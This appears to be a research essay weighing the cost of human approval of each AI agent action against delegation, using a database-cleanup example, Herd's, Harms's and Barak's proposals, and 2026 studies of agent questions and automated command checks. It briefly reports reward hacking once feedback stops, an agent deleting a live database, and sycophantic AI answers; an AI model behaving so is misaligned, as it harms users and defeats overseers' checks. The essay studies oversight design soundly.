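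Experiments that Tallinn and Ngo describe suggest that it is risky to stop providing human feedback. Researchers trained "reward models" to imitate human evaluations, then used them to train other AI systems. A small amount of human feedback was surprisingly effective when used this way. But when people stopped providing new feedback, the systems eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward models still scored highly. If all the feedback were prepared in advance, it would stop before the agent started work, so Christiano's fallback of a small continuing overhead looks like the safer of his two answers.

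Hubinger also discussed "microscope AI", a proposal in which people study what a model has learned and then make the decisions themselves. He thought this could be competitive if advanced AI is mainly used for a small number of high-quality decisions, such as those of a chief executive. Customers might even pay extra for a human decision-maker, because other people would find it easier to negotiate with one. But he didn't think it would help with low-level decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much. The database job, with its 600 small steps, is much closer to that case.

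### How much time review adds

A short formula shows what an overhead of 1% allows. Suppose an agent takes *n* actions and spends *t* seconds on each. Without review, the job takes *n* × *t* seconds. A person now reviews a share *f* of the actions for *r* seconds each, and the agent waits during every review. This adds *n* × *f* × *r* seconds. Overhead is the added time divided by the original time:

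overhead = *f* × *r* / *t*

The number of actions cancels out, so a long job has the same percentage overhead as a short one.

In the database job, suppose each of the 600 actions takes the agent 5 seconds and each review takes the manager 30 seconds. The agent's own work takes 50 minutes. If the manager reviews every action, *f* is 1 and the overhead is 30/5, or 600%, which adds five hours. To keep the overhead at 1%, *f* has to be 0.01 × 5/30, so the manager can review only one of the 600 actions. That review saves the service-contract customers only if it covers the deletion that affects them.

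The result depends heavily on how long the agent's actions take. With reviews of 30 seconds, the figures are:

| Time the agent spends per action | Overhead if a person reviews every action | Share a person can review at 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 6,000% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 5 seconds | 600% | 1 in 600 |
| 1 minute | 50% | 1 in 50 |
| 50 minutes | 1% | Every action |

This fits Hubinger's remark about chief executives, since half a minute of review hardly matters when each decision takes most of an hour to prepare. It also means the objection to waiting for approval of each action gets stronger as agents get faster, unless review speeds up too.

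Christiano suggests that a system might consult its overseer 0.001% of the time, which fits easily within his 1%. Even if the overseer spent an hour on each case, the overhead for an agent whose actions take 5 seconds each would be 0.72%. This figure measures human labour, since the agent doesn't have to wait for the answer.

The formula leaves out the time the manager takes to notice a request. If that takes ten minutes, the one review in the database job takes 630 seconds instead of 30, and the overhead rises from 1% to 21%. An agent that asks at six in the evening may wait until morning.

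Parallel work can reduce the delay from approvals, but it can also increase the demand for reviewers. An agent waiting for an answer about a deletion could continue to count records elsewhere in the database, which would hide some of the delay. But a company with many agents must share reviewers among them. At an overhead of 1%, each agent needs about 36 seconds of a person's time for every hour it works, so one person working without breaks could serve roughly 100 agents if their requests never overlapped. A million agents would need about 10,000 people reviewing at any moment. If a person reviewed every action, a single agent with 5-second actions would take up six-sevenths of that person's time. Christiano didn't treat a large total as a problem in itself. In another discussion, he wrote that a competitive system could use a very large number of human hours in the future, provided it used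 relatively few now.

The formula also includes the time that review takes but leaves out the mistakes it prevents. Suppose the company would need 80 hours to rebuild its contract records after the wrong deletion. Five hours of full review would then save time on average if it had more than a one-in-sixteen chance of preventing this loss. Unsupervised speed can also do damage in competitive markets. Tallinn and Ngo cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-frequency trading algorithms entered a feedback loop that made prices crash within minutes.

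Whether competition rewards careful review depends on who bears the losses from mistakes. A company that destroys its own records bears much of the loss, so it has a reason to spend the five hours on review. If the loss falls mainly on customers, a rival that skips the review can still finish sooner and charge less.

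## What instruction-following proposals since 2023 ask of the human

The overhead of a design depends on what share of the AI's actions wait for a person's approval. Seth Herd, Max Harms and Boaz Barak each published an instruction-following proposal in 2024 or 2025, but none of them gives a figure. They describe what the AI should want or how it should behave, so readers have to infer from examples and passing remarks when it would contact a person.

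### An AI that wants to be told

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd proposed making instruction-following the central goal of the first AGIs. The AI would want to do what its principal has told it in the past, would tell it now, and will tell it in the future. If it cared only about the last instruction, it might pursue that one obsessively. Caring about future instructions would give it a reason to stay able to receive them and carry them out.

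Such an AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than what they want deep down. Herd doesn't even want it to aim at being helpful, because it would then have to decide for itself what counts as help. In the database job, the agent would try to work out what the manager meant by "old", but it wouldn't redesign the whole database just because it thought a tidier one would make the manager happier.

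Herd also calls this design "do what I mean and check", and explains the checking by describing a good employee. The first time the boss asks for a set of reports, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. An employee who is quite certain that the boss needs a holiday still asks before arranging one. An employee told to create a European division doesn't make elaborate plans and commitments, even if they are sure the plans would work. The boss will want to choose between plans, because each has different side effects that open some opportunities and close others.

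The employee has two reasons to check with the boss. First, the employee may be unsure what the boss meant, and Herd expects a good employee to estimate that doubt accurately. Second, some steps limit what the boss can ask for later, as spending the whole budget on the European division would, even if the instruction was perfectly clear. Both reasons apply to the office manager's database. The agent should ask because "old" has several meanings and because the manager can't change their mind about a record after the agent has permanently deleted it.

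Setting up a European division takes thousands of emails, calls and forms. In Herd's analogy, the boss delegates this work to someone who consults the boss about plans and large commitments, but the boss doesn't read each email before it goes out.

### A loop inside the AI's motives

Herd described his AI as only semi-autonomous, with "a human-in-the-loop component as a core part of their motivational system". This component is part of the AI's motives, though "human-in-the-loop" sounds like a gate on its actions. An agent that wants to check before deleting records will check, but if its motive is slightly different, or it sees nothing worth asking about, the design has no separate mechanism to stop the command. A permission setting in the database software would stop the command whatever the agent wanted. Herd acknowledges that the approach depends on the AI's motives and says it won't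 work if the AI doesn't try to do what people ask.

Herd also describes oversight mainly of the system's development, rather than of its actions. He wants people to monitor and guide that development so that an AI that is only roughly aligned can help them align it better as it gets smarter. He expected this to become "increasingly high-level oversight" as the AI's intelligence grew. A developer who spends a week questioning each new version provides this kind of oversight, even if the AI takes a million actions between versions.

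Herd's defence of instruction-following AI makes it easier to confuse delegation with approval of each action. He admitted that a human in the loop sounds like a non-starter if superintelligent AIs think millions of times faster than people, but answered that AI will probably improve slowly enough for people to supervise it collaboratively for a significant time. Slow improvement matters during development because people need time to find the faults in one version before the next arrives. But his answer could suggest that people must also keep up with the AI's thinking while it works, which the design doesn't require. They only have to keep up with decisions important enough for the AI to raise.

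### Four jobs for one person

Herd also lists ways people can use such an AI to help keep it aligned. They can instruct it to tell the truth, to check before doing anything consequential, and to run internal reviews that predict consequences. They can ask how it would interpret various commands and how its alignment could go wrong. They can also study its internal workings to learn what it understands by "the truth". He recommends repeating these steps as the AI gets smarter.

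In the analogy and the list together, the person gives instructions, answers questions, reviews predicted results, and can order the AI to stop.

| The person's job | Who starts the exchange? | Does the agent wait? | In the database job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | The person | Yes, before the task begins | The manager types the instruction |
| Answerer of questions | The agent | Yes, if it decides to ask | The agent asks what "old" means |
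| Reviewer of predicted results | The agent, usually because someone told it to predict them | Only if its instructions say so | The agent predicts that it will delete 4,000 customers, 300 of them under contract |
| Holder of the stop order | The person | No | The manager types "stop" at action 150 |

None of these jobs requires the human to approve every action before it happens. Answering the agent's questions comes closest, and would become per-action approval if the agent asked about every action, but under Herd's rule it asks only about those it recognises as consequential. The internal reviews may not involve a person, because the AI can predict the consequences, find nothing wrong and carry on.

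The principal can ask how the AI would interpret a command before giving it. The manager could type, "If I told you to clear out the old customer records, what would you do?" If the agent answered that it would delete the records of everyone who hadn't ordered in two years, the manager might remember the service contracts. This takes one exchange instead of 600. But it has the same weakness as the genie's preview, because the answer may not mention contracts.

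Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, but he cited no measurement. He suggested that this might be adequate if the principal asked questions diligently and was willing to shut the system down and re-engineer it. Even if his estimate was right, an agent could misread nearly one instruction in ten, which would leave many mistakes for the principal to catch.

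### Harms on asking too much

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an alternative in June 2024 as independent work. *0. CAST* (2024) introduces the series, whose name is short for "corrigibility as singular target". Harms would make corrigibility the AI's only top-level goal. Besides accepting orders to stop, a corrigible AI in his sense would treat itself as a flawed tool and try to keep its principal able to fix its flaws and mistakes. He expects obedience, transparency, caution and low impact to follow from this one aim. Adding other top-level goals would be risky, because the AI might resist correction to protect them.

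This also gives the person the job of correcting the AI itself. An AI that only follows instructions would describe its faults if the person told it to, while Harms's AI would look for them and report them without being asked.

Harms illustrates the idea with short stories about an agent called Cora and her principal, Prince. The stories are more specific than Herd's employee analogy about when an AI should ask. When Prince tells Cora to make the house look nice, she guesses what he means but sees several other plausible readings, so she asks. She keeps asking until more questions would probably break his earlier instruction not to bother him so much. Then she starts with changes he could reverse, such as putting rubbish in a bin instead of burning it.

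That earlier instruction came after Prince complained that she was reporting trivial things, such as blowing out a candle. They worked out what she should tell him immediately, what could wait for a convenient moment and what she should only write in her journal. They also set a time to review the arrangement.

Cora doesn't always wait when she can't reach Prince. In one story, he sends her to buy bread, and she overhears that he is gluten-intolerant. Unable to check with him, she buys ordinary bread as instructed, partly because the shop accepts returns. In another, Prince orders her to kill a burglar. She warns him that he can't undo this and suggests disabling the man instead, but she obeys when Prince says he understands and insists. Prince can therefore still order something terrible, as long as he knows what he is ordering.

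In the database job, Cora would probably count and compare records without asking, then ask what "old" meant before changing anything. She would also prefer archiving records to deleting them. The manager might answer a few questions over the 600 actions.

Harms also describes Ink, an agent who isn't corrigible. In a story he labels "Human-In-Loop", Prince tells Ink to draw pictures of cats, and she questions him in detail before each one. When he leaves the room and tells her to stay there and keep working, she follows him to make sure he is still involved. Prince has delegated the drawing, so Ink disobeys him by insisting on his involvement. Harms uses the label for a mistake, and so separates approval of each action from delegation more clearly than Herd, who uses "human-in-the-loop" for something he wants the AI to have.

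Cora can demand a lot of attention too. In one story, she half-follows Prince around while he is trying to relax, because she wants him to notice any flaws in her. She leaves him alone only after he explains that rest will help him correct her well. Harms counts this intrusiveness as a downside of the design. How often Cora interrupts therefore depends partly on the limits Prince sets, and a principal who finds questions annoying could make those limits too strict.

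Harms wouldn't rely on the AI's motives alone. He also supports cutting an experimental AI off from networks, installing several off switches, and slowing it down so that people have time to consider its actions. Slowing the AI down comes closest to per-action approval, but it is a separate precaution that researchers could apply to an AI with any goal. He doesn't expect these precautions to be enough in the long run, because a much smarter system could find ways around them.

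The stories describe how Harms wants an AI to behave, but there is little evidence about whether training would produce that behaviour, including Cora's judgement about when to ask. Essentially no empirical work had tested the proposal, according to Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with Harms. Harms has also become less confident in parts of it. In notes he later added to *0. CAST*, he wrote that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically had "failed catastrophically". He also linked to a November 2025 critique in which he found flaws in his picture of almost-corrigible AIs gradually becoming fully corrigible. He still thinks some of the work is valuable.

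### Barak on work too complex to watch

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, starts *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) by assuming that people can solve the technical problem of alignment. He defines a solution as one in which AIs follow people's principles, regulations and instructions, respecting the intent as well as the words, and people can find out what the AIs did and why, in as much detail as they want. People could ask the AIs directly, read the reasoning the AIs write out as they work, or examine the AIs' internal workings.

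Barak wants AIs to follow instructions accurately "even in settings too complex for direct human oversight". Approving each action would offer little protection in those settings, because the person couldn't tell a good action from a bad one. The person's role is to give instructions and investigate what the AI does.

He gives no rule for when the AI should consult anyone. He expects it to apply people's intent reasonably to new situations, so an agent that came across the service-contract customers should realise that the manager wouldn't want to lose them. It might ask, or just leave their records alone. If it deleted the records anyway, the manager could ask why and get an honest answer, which would help with the next job but wouldn't restore them.

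Later in the essay, Barak discusses governments with AIs that obey too well. He points out that disobedient people have sometimes protected the public, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983. Barak therefore wants to keep "humans in the loop" in high-stakes settings and make sure they don't become "rubber stamps" for the AI's decisions.

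These humans need the power to refuse, so their role is close to per-action approval for the most serious decisions. But the office manager's approvals protect the manager from the agent's mistakes, whereas Barak's humans protect everyone else from a principal who gives bad orders. They are more like an office privacy officer who has to agree before anyone, including the manager, deletes customer data.

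Barak asks for human judgement as an additional safeguard, so he doesn't claim that obedience provides the protection of approval. His proposal has a difficulty when a decision is both high-stakes and too complex for direct oversight. A reviewer could then judge the decision only by questioning the AI, and the review would be a formality unless the AI answered faithfully. Barak assumes faithful answers at the start of the essay and explicitly doesn't defend that assumption there.

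In the discussion under *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak said that chatbots and coding agents in 2025 passed their output to a person who was responsible for the results, which let developers tolerate quite a lot of misalignment. He didn't expect this to last long. This kind of review works when the output is a draft or code that nobody has run yet. It couldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database before anyone could review its work.

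Barak also said that by "instruction following" he meant respecting a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. He excluded obeying hypothetical future instructions, but Herd thinks an AI that doesn't care about those would resist a changed order. A chain of command determines whether the agent should obey the manager or the company's owner when they disagree, but not how often it should ask either of them.

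### Herd's second look

By May 2025, when he published *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd thought the approach was harder than he had believed but more likely to be tried. He also described checking differently, though he didn't present this as a change. In 2024, "do what I mean and check" was his name for the AI's central goal. In 2025, he wrote that people could *instruct* an AI to do what they meant and check. Under the later description, an agent might act on its best guess if its manager forgets to give this instruction.

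Herd again suggested having the AI predict the likely results of major requests before carrying them out. He said this wouldn't be foolproof and that its value would depend on how well the AI could predict. He didn't say whether the AI should wait for a person to read the prediction before acting.

Herd was clearer about consultation in the comments under the essay. One reader argued that an AI could follow instructions perfectly only if it perfectly understood its principal's values, so the approach couldn't avoid the difficulty of teaching an AI those values. Herd agreed that perfection would require this, but he thought instruction-following could tolerate more mistakes. The principal can explain at any length, and the AI can ask them questions "as much as it thinks it needs to", or as earlier instructions require. The principal's answers therefore make up for what the AI doesn't understand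 about the principal. But unless the principal has given it a rule, the AI decides how many questions to ask.

Another reader asked whether a principal could simply tell a superintelligent AI to act autonomously and do the right thing, then never interact with it again. Herd replied that he was thinking of systems with the "capability for unlimited autonomy", although the AI's understanding of "the right thing" would be a problem. In principle, the human might only need to give one instruction. This exchange does not describe a person approving each action, although a reader who knew only the 2024 phrase about a human in the loop could easily picture that.

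In the same discussion, Herd supported a reader's suggestion for a further kind of human review, saying he had imagined something similar. An AI could report worrying requests to the company hosting it. Automated checks would follow, and staff would look at accounts that triggered far more reports than usual. These reviewers would be looking for customers who misuse the AI, so they might never see a well-meaning manager's agent delete the wrong records.

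### Customers, principals and unwelcome answers

In a reply to Herd's 2024 post, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued that customers will want AI that serves their own goals. He said most people wouldn't have signed up for GPT-4 if it had used its time and computing power for whatever was best for humanity, however admirable that would have been. Herd agreed and saw this as another reason to expect developers to choose instruction-following over value alignment.

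Barnett's argument is about whose goals an AI will serve, so it supports delegation and per-action approval equally well. Another reader wanted the AI to check with the human more often. They complained that AI tools often did the wrong thing on coding tasks instead of asking, and that guessing how much to explain in advance wasted time and effort. They expected commercial pressure to produce something like Herd's design.

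Barnett and Herd also had different people in mind as the human in charge. Barnett imagined an economy of many AIs that mostly serve their customers. Herd expected the principal to be the developer, or more likely a government that had taken control of the system. The principal would then instruct the AI to follow customers' requests within certain limits. In that case, the office manager would be a customer, and the agent would obey the manager only because the principal had told it to. "Check before doing anything consequential" would then leave unclear whom the agent should check with. The manager is the obvious person to ask about service contracts, but Herd doesn't say which decisions should go to the customer and which to the principal.

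AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised the more basic objection that instructing an AI to tell the truth doesn't make people want to hear it. He worried most about questions whose answers nobody can easily check, such as whether an alignment method will keep working for superintelligent AI. During training, people may reward the answers they like, even if they have asked for the truth. An AI trained this way would still claim to be truthful, and might believe it. When people use the AI, they can find reasons to distrust it on exactly the questions where it disagrees with them. In a competitive market, they may choose a product that tells them what they want to hear. Byrnes thought that methods such as having AIs debate each other might help with training, but not with users' distrust or their choice of products.

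This objection makes two of the person's four jobs less effective. Suppose the manager has promised a clean database by Friday and asks the agent whether two years is a safe cut-off. An agent trained to please might say yes. A more honest agent might predict that the deletion will remove 300 customers under contract, but the manager might decide that the prediction is probably wrong. The deletion goes ahead in both cases, even though the manager took part.

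Herd replied that Byrnes seemed to be thinking of mass deployment. He expected the most powerful systems to have only a few principals, who would be among the smarter people and not especially impulsive, though he wasn't sure that would be good enough. Having fewer principals would reduce the market pressure Byrnes described, but it wouldn't stop a small group from rewarding answers they liked in training or dismissing a warning that their favourite project was unsafe.

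## Whether delegation escapes the cost objection

The cost objection assumes an AI that must wait for a person before each action. An instruction-following AI waits only for its instruction and then does the work, so the office manager no longer spends five hours clicking "allow". Needing an instruction doesn't put it at a disadvantage, because a rival agent also needs someone to tell it what to do. On this view, the objection is sound against per-action approval but doesn't apply to delegation.

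A critic can still object that the safety Herd and Harms hope for depends on the AI's questions, its checks before consequential steps and, in Herd's case, its predictions of results. If a person has to answer the questions or read the predictions, that takes time, and it achieves little if the person doesn't understand them. Delegation without checks escapes the objection, but Herd and Harms defend a slower form that includes them.

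### What three consultations cost

Suppose the agent consults the manager three times during the database job. It asks what "old" means, then whether to archive or delete, and finally whether its list of deletions looks right. The agent waits ten minutes for each answer, including the time the manager takes to notice the request. This adds 30 minutes to a 50-minute job, or 60%. Approving all 600 actions would add 600%, ten times as much as delegation with these checks.

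If the agent becomes ten times faster, its own work takes five minutes. The manager is no faster, so the three consultations now add 600% overhead.

| Agent's speed | Agent's own work | Overhead of three ten-minute consultations | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 50 minutes | 60% | 80 minutes |
| 10 times faster | 5 minutes | 600% | 35 minutes |
| 100 times faster | 30 seconds | 6,000% | About 30 minutes |
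| A million times faster | 3 milliseconds | 60,000,000% | 30 minutes |

The company still gains from the faster agent, which delivers its database in 35 minutes instead of 80. But a competitor whose agent consults no one finishes in five. At any given speed, the handicap is much smaller under delegation than under per-action approval, but in both cases it grows as the agent gets faster. To stay within Christiano's 1%, the agent would have to work 50 hours for every three consultations.

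### Minds a million times faster

Herd conceded that a human in the loop sounds like a non-starter for AIs that think millions of times faster than people. An AI a million times faster would do about 5,700 years of human thinking in 50 hours, and it could ask only three questions in that time and stay within the 1%. Herd's concession is therefore right for a contest of pure thought, and it counts against his own design as well as against approval of each action.

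Few jobs consist only of thinking, though. The database takes time to run each deletion, however quickly the agent chooses it. If the commands take 20 minutes in total, even an infinitely fast agent needs 20 minutes, and the three consultations add 150% to that. Herd's other example, setting up a European division, involves landlords, recruits and regulators who may take months, so half an hour with the boss would add little to the total time.

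Herd responded to his own concession by arguing that "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, will probably be slow. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he counts anything that takes months or years as relatively slow. That would give developers time to correct each version, but it wouldn't reduce the overhead in the table. If a company ran the same model on faster chips, the overhead of three consultations could rise from 60% to 600% with no gain in the AI's intelligence. A slow takeoff mainly postpones the point at which AIs are fast enough for the concession to apply.

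Recent evidence makes even that less certain. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control of the work.

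Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Most people in the field who worry about extreme risks still think those risks are more likely a few years away. A one-year takeoff would be slow by Herd's definition, but a developer who had to work through several versions in that year would have little time to question any of them.

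### When a question pays for itself

A half-hour consultation saves time on average if it lowers the probability of an 80-hour rebuild by more than 1 in 160. The table omits this saving and counts every consultation as a loss.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a rule for asking on this principle. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and works out the expected value of the best action it could take now. For each question it might ask, it imagines the possible answers, finds the best action after each one, and averages the results according to how likely the answers are. The value of the question is the difference:

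value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − expected value of acting now

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts if no question is worth that burden. In the database job, suppose getting an answer takes ten minutes and settles the matter, while a wrong deletion wastes 80 hours. The agent should ask whenever it estimates more than a 1 in 480 chance that it has misread the instruction.

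The researchers tested the rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. They set the cost of a question themselves to represent the user's effort. A company might also count the work its agent could have done while waiting for an answer. That cost rises as the agent gets faster, so the agent would ask fewer questions each year even though nobody had decided to make it less careful.

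Speed also makes reversible mistakes quicker to fix. If the fast agent archives records instead of deleting them, it can undo a wrong guess and start again in about five minutes, while asking the manager takes ten. It therefore makes sense for the agent to go ahead and let the manager look at the result. A mistaken permanent deletion does as much harm as before, so it is still worth asking first.

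Experiments suggest that a few questions can recover much of the success lost to vague instructions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from the instructions for 100 software-tool tasks, chosen because leading models could complete them with full instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete versions, and on 78% when it could question a simulated user. It asked questions in 73% of its runs, averaging 1.1 questions in those runs. If each answer took ten minutes, the model would wait an average of about eight minutes per run.

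The benefit of being able to ask questions varied a lot between models. On a set of code-repair tasks, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 coding and database-query tasks and gave each one three to five gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing. For example, one query asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time when it had all the information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. The other three models did worse.

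Only 54% of its questions on those tasks concerned a real gap, so a person would have to read nearly two questions for every useful one. It found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written task. The manager therefore can't deal with every question before the job starts, and many will come up halfway through, when the manager is busy with something else. Training may reduce the waste. The researchers trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it also completed more tasks.

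Neither experiment measured a person's time, because language models played the users. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't quantify the burden of interrupting someone. The results support the claim that a well-chosen question improves the work, but they can't show whether asking it is worth ten minutes of a real manager's time.

### Working while waiting

While an agent waits for the manager's reply, it can count records, take a backup or switch to another company's database. Switching jobs keeps the agent productive, so the wait is only a small disadvantage in a market that rewards total output. But switching doesn't get this manager's database finished any sooner, which is what matters if the first to finish wins.

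Carrying on with the same job is riskier, because the agent may be building on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested this with 84 tasks from which someone had removed a piece of information. They supplied the missing piece at a fixed point during the work, anywhere from 10% to 90% of the way through. On tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, the success rates over three attempts were:

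| When the agent learned the goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

Delay reduced success rates less sharply when the agent lacked an input, such as which file to use. Agents that got the answer early succeeded on 46% of tasks, those that got it halfway through on 36%, and those that never got it on 33%.

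The samples are small, with most of the figures for unclear goals based on only 18 pairings of task and model, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The abstract claims that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but on the code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, against 46% for agents that never learned it. Still, the tool-use results suggest that an agent should stop and wait if it doesn't know what "old" means, but can safely keep going if it only needs to know where to save the report.

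The models timed their questions poorly. In 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came about halfway through on average. An answer about the agent's goal has lost much of its value by then, but the person still has to spend time giving it.

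### Who the rival is

If the rival is another instruction-following agent with the same checks, it also loses the half hour, so neither side falls behind by consulting people. An agent can still gain an advantage by needing to ask fewer questions or by having managers who answer faster.

A more likely threat is the same agent with an instruction to skip the checks, which a manager in a hurry could give without any new technology. Pu and colleagues tested a milder version of this instruction with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some runs they told it that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and in others that the user was present and waiting to answer. It asked 124 questions in 300 runs for the executive and 266 for the attentive user. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 17 points with the executive and by 26 with the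 attentive user.

Under these conditions, an agent that asked less than half as often kept about two-thirds of the benefit. That would be a bad trade if the lost third included the service contracts, but a company under pressure could easily accept it and cut the questions again the following year. Herd similarly warned that a race might push developers to sacrifice safety when they move to a new model design, which is also when they most need time to question it.

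A value-aligned AI that consults no one would have a different advantage, because it could choose a plan for the European division and carry it out while Herd's employee waits for the boss to pick one. But it couldn't work out from good values alone what the manager meant by "old", or that some customers had agreed to contracts by phone, so it would have to ask or guess like any other agent. It would save time only where it already had the information and the person would have added nothing but permission.

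Herd doubts that anyone will build a value-aligned AI soon, because people aren't close to knowing what they want such an AI to do in the far future, or how to specify it. If he is right, the first instruction-following AIs won't have to compete with one. They might still have to compete with an AI whose makers specified its values badly, since it wouldn't have to wait for humans either. That is closer to the rival Wei Dai feared, and Herd's doubt about specifying values is no reason to think it won't appear.

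### Whether the ceiling on quality rises

Under delegation, an AI agent is no longer limited to actions that a person would approve one by one. For example, an agent deleting database records can build an index without asking a manager who would have refused, and the deletions finish an hour sooner.

Human judgment still limits the results whenever the AI consults someone about a plan. Suppose an AI finds an excellent way to set up the European division, for reasons the boss can't follow. Under Herd's rule it has to present the options even if it is sure, and the boss may choose a worse one. The AI could explain its reasoning at length, but that adds to the delay. Delegation therefore gives people a few chances to reject a good idea instead of hundreds, but each matters more, because a poor choice of plan can do far more harm than a missing index.

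For now, a person's judgement about plans probably improves the result more often than it spoils it. In November 2026, METR tested models on open-ended work as well as tasks that a computer can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests concern research, and a model might do better with business plans. If AIs become better than people at this kind of judgement too, consulting a person about a plan will start to make it worse.

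### What companies gain by not waiting

The longer the task an agent can finish from one instruction, the more a company gains by not approving each step. METR measures task length with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks for METR's November update (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a time horizon of about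 one human working week for recent models, doubling every 3.6 months.

Real work is harder than these tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR itself acknowledged how its original tasks differ from real work. A computer could score all of them, none involved other autonomous agents, and very few penalized mistakes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark projections with data from inside two AI companies. It estimates that AI can complete real research tasks with an 80% success rate when they are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. The projections were 41 and 33 times longer. A company that needs an 80% success rate may therefore have to delegate work in small pieces, with a person returning after each one.

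There is also some evidence of what companies gain when people stop approving each action. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code, so that an automated check, rather than a person, reviews each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, users of this mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Anthropic made the comparison itself and doesn't explain how. These users may already have been more productive, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure code quality.

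Even at face value, 25% is far less than the overhead formula implies, since a team that escaped an overhead of 600% could do seven times as much. The difference is probably because developers approve most requests in far less than 30 seconds, many had already told the tool to stop asking about common commands, and running an agent is only part of producing software. Per-action approval may therefore slow today's companies enough to make people want to abandon it, but not enough to determine which companies survive.

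The gain may be larger for work that no one is awake to approve. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of Anthropic's customer stories, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. If it had stopped at 11 p.m. to ask a question, it would have lost most of the night. An engineer at the software company Gusto still checks every step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure, because he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

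## How much approving each action catches in practice

How much protection a company loses when it stops approving each action depends partly on how often people would have refused the actions they ought to refuse. The company loses a lot if the office manager would have refused every bad deletion. But if the manager would have clicked "allow" 600 times without reading, delegation saves an afternoon and leaves the company no less safe.

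### One dangerous command among routine ones

Before making an automated check the default in its coding agent, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

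Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check, a separate AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well regardless of session length.

Anthropic also compared the two decisions on each command. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

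| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the check alone.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was changing the product's default setting. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so they had much less reason to stop and read a command than someone who sees one aimed at their employer's live database. But they knew they were under evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual.

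A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. Anthropic did not give a false alarm rate for the testers. It reported in March 2026 that the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees' work.

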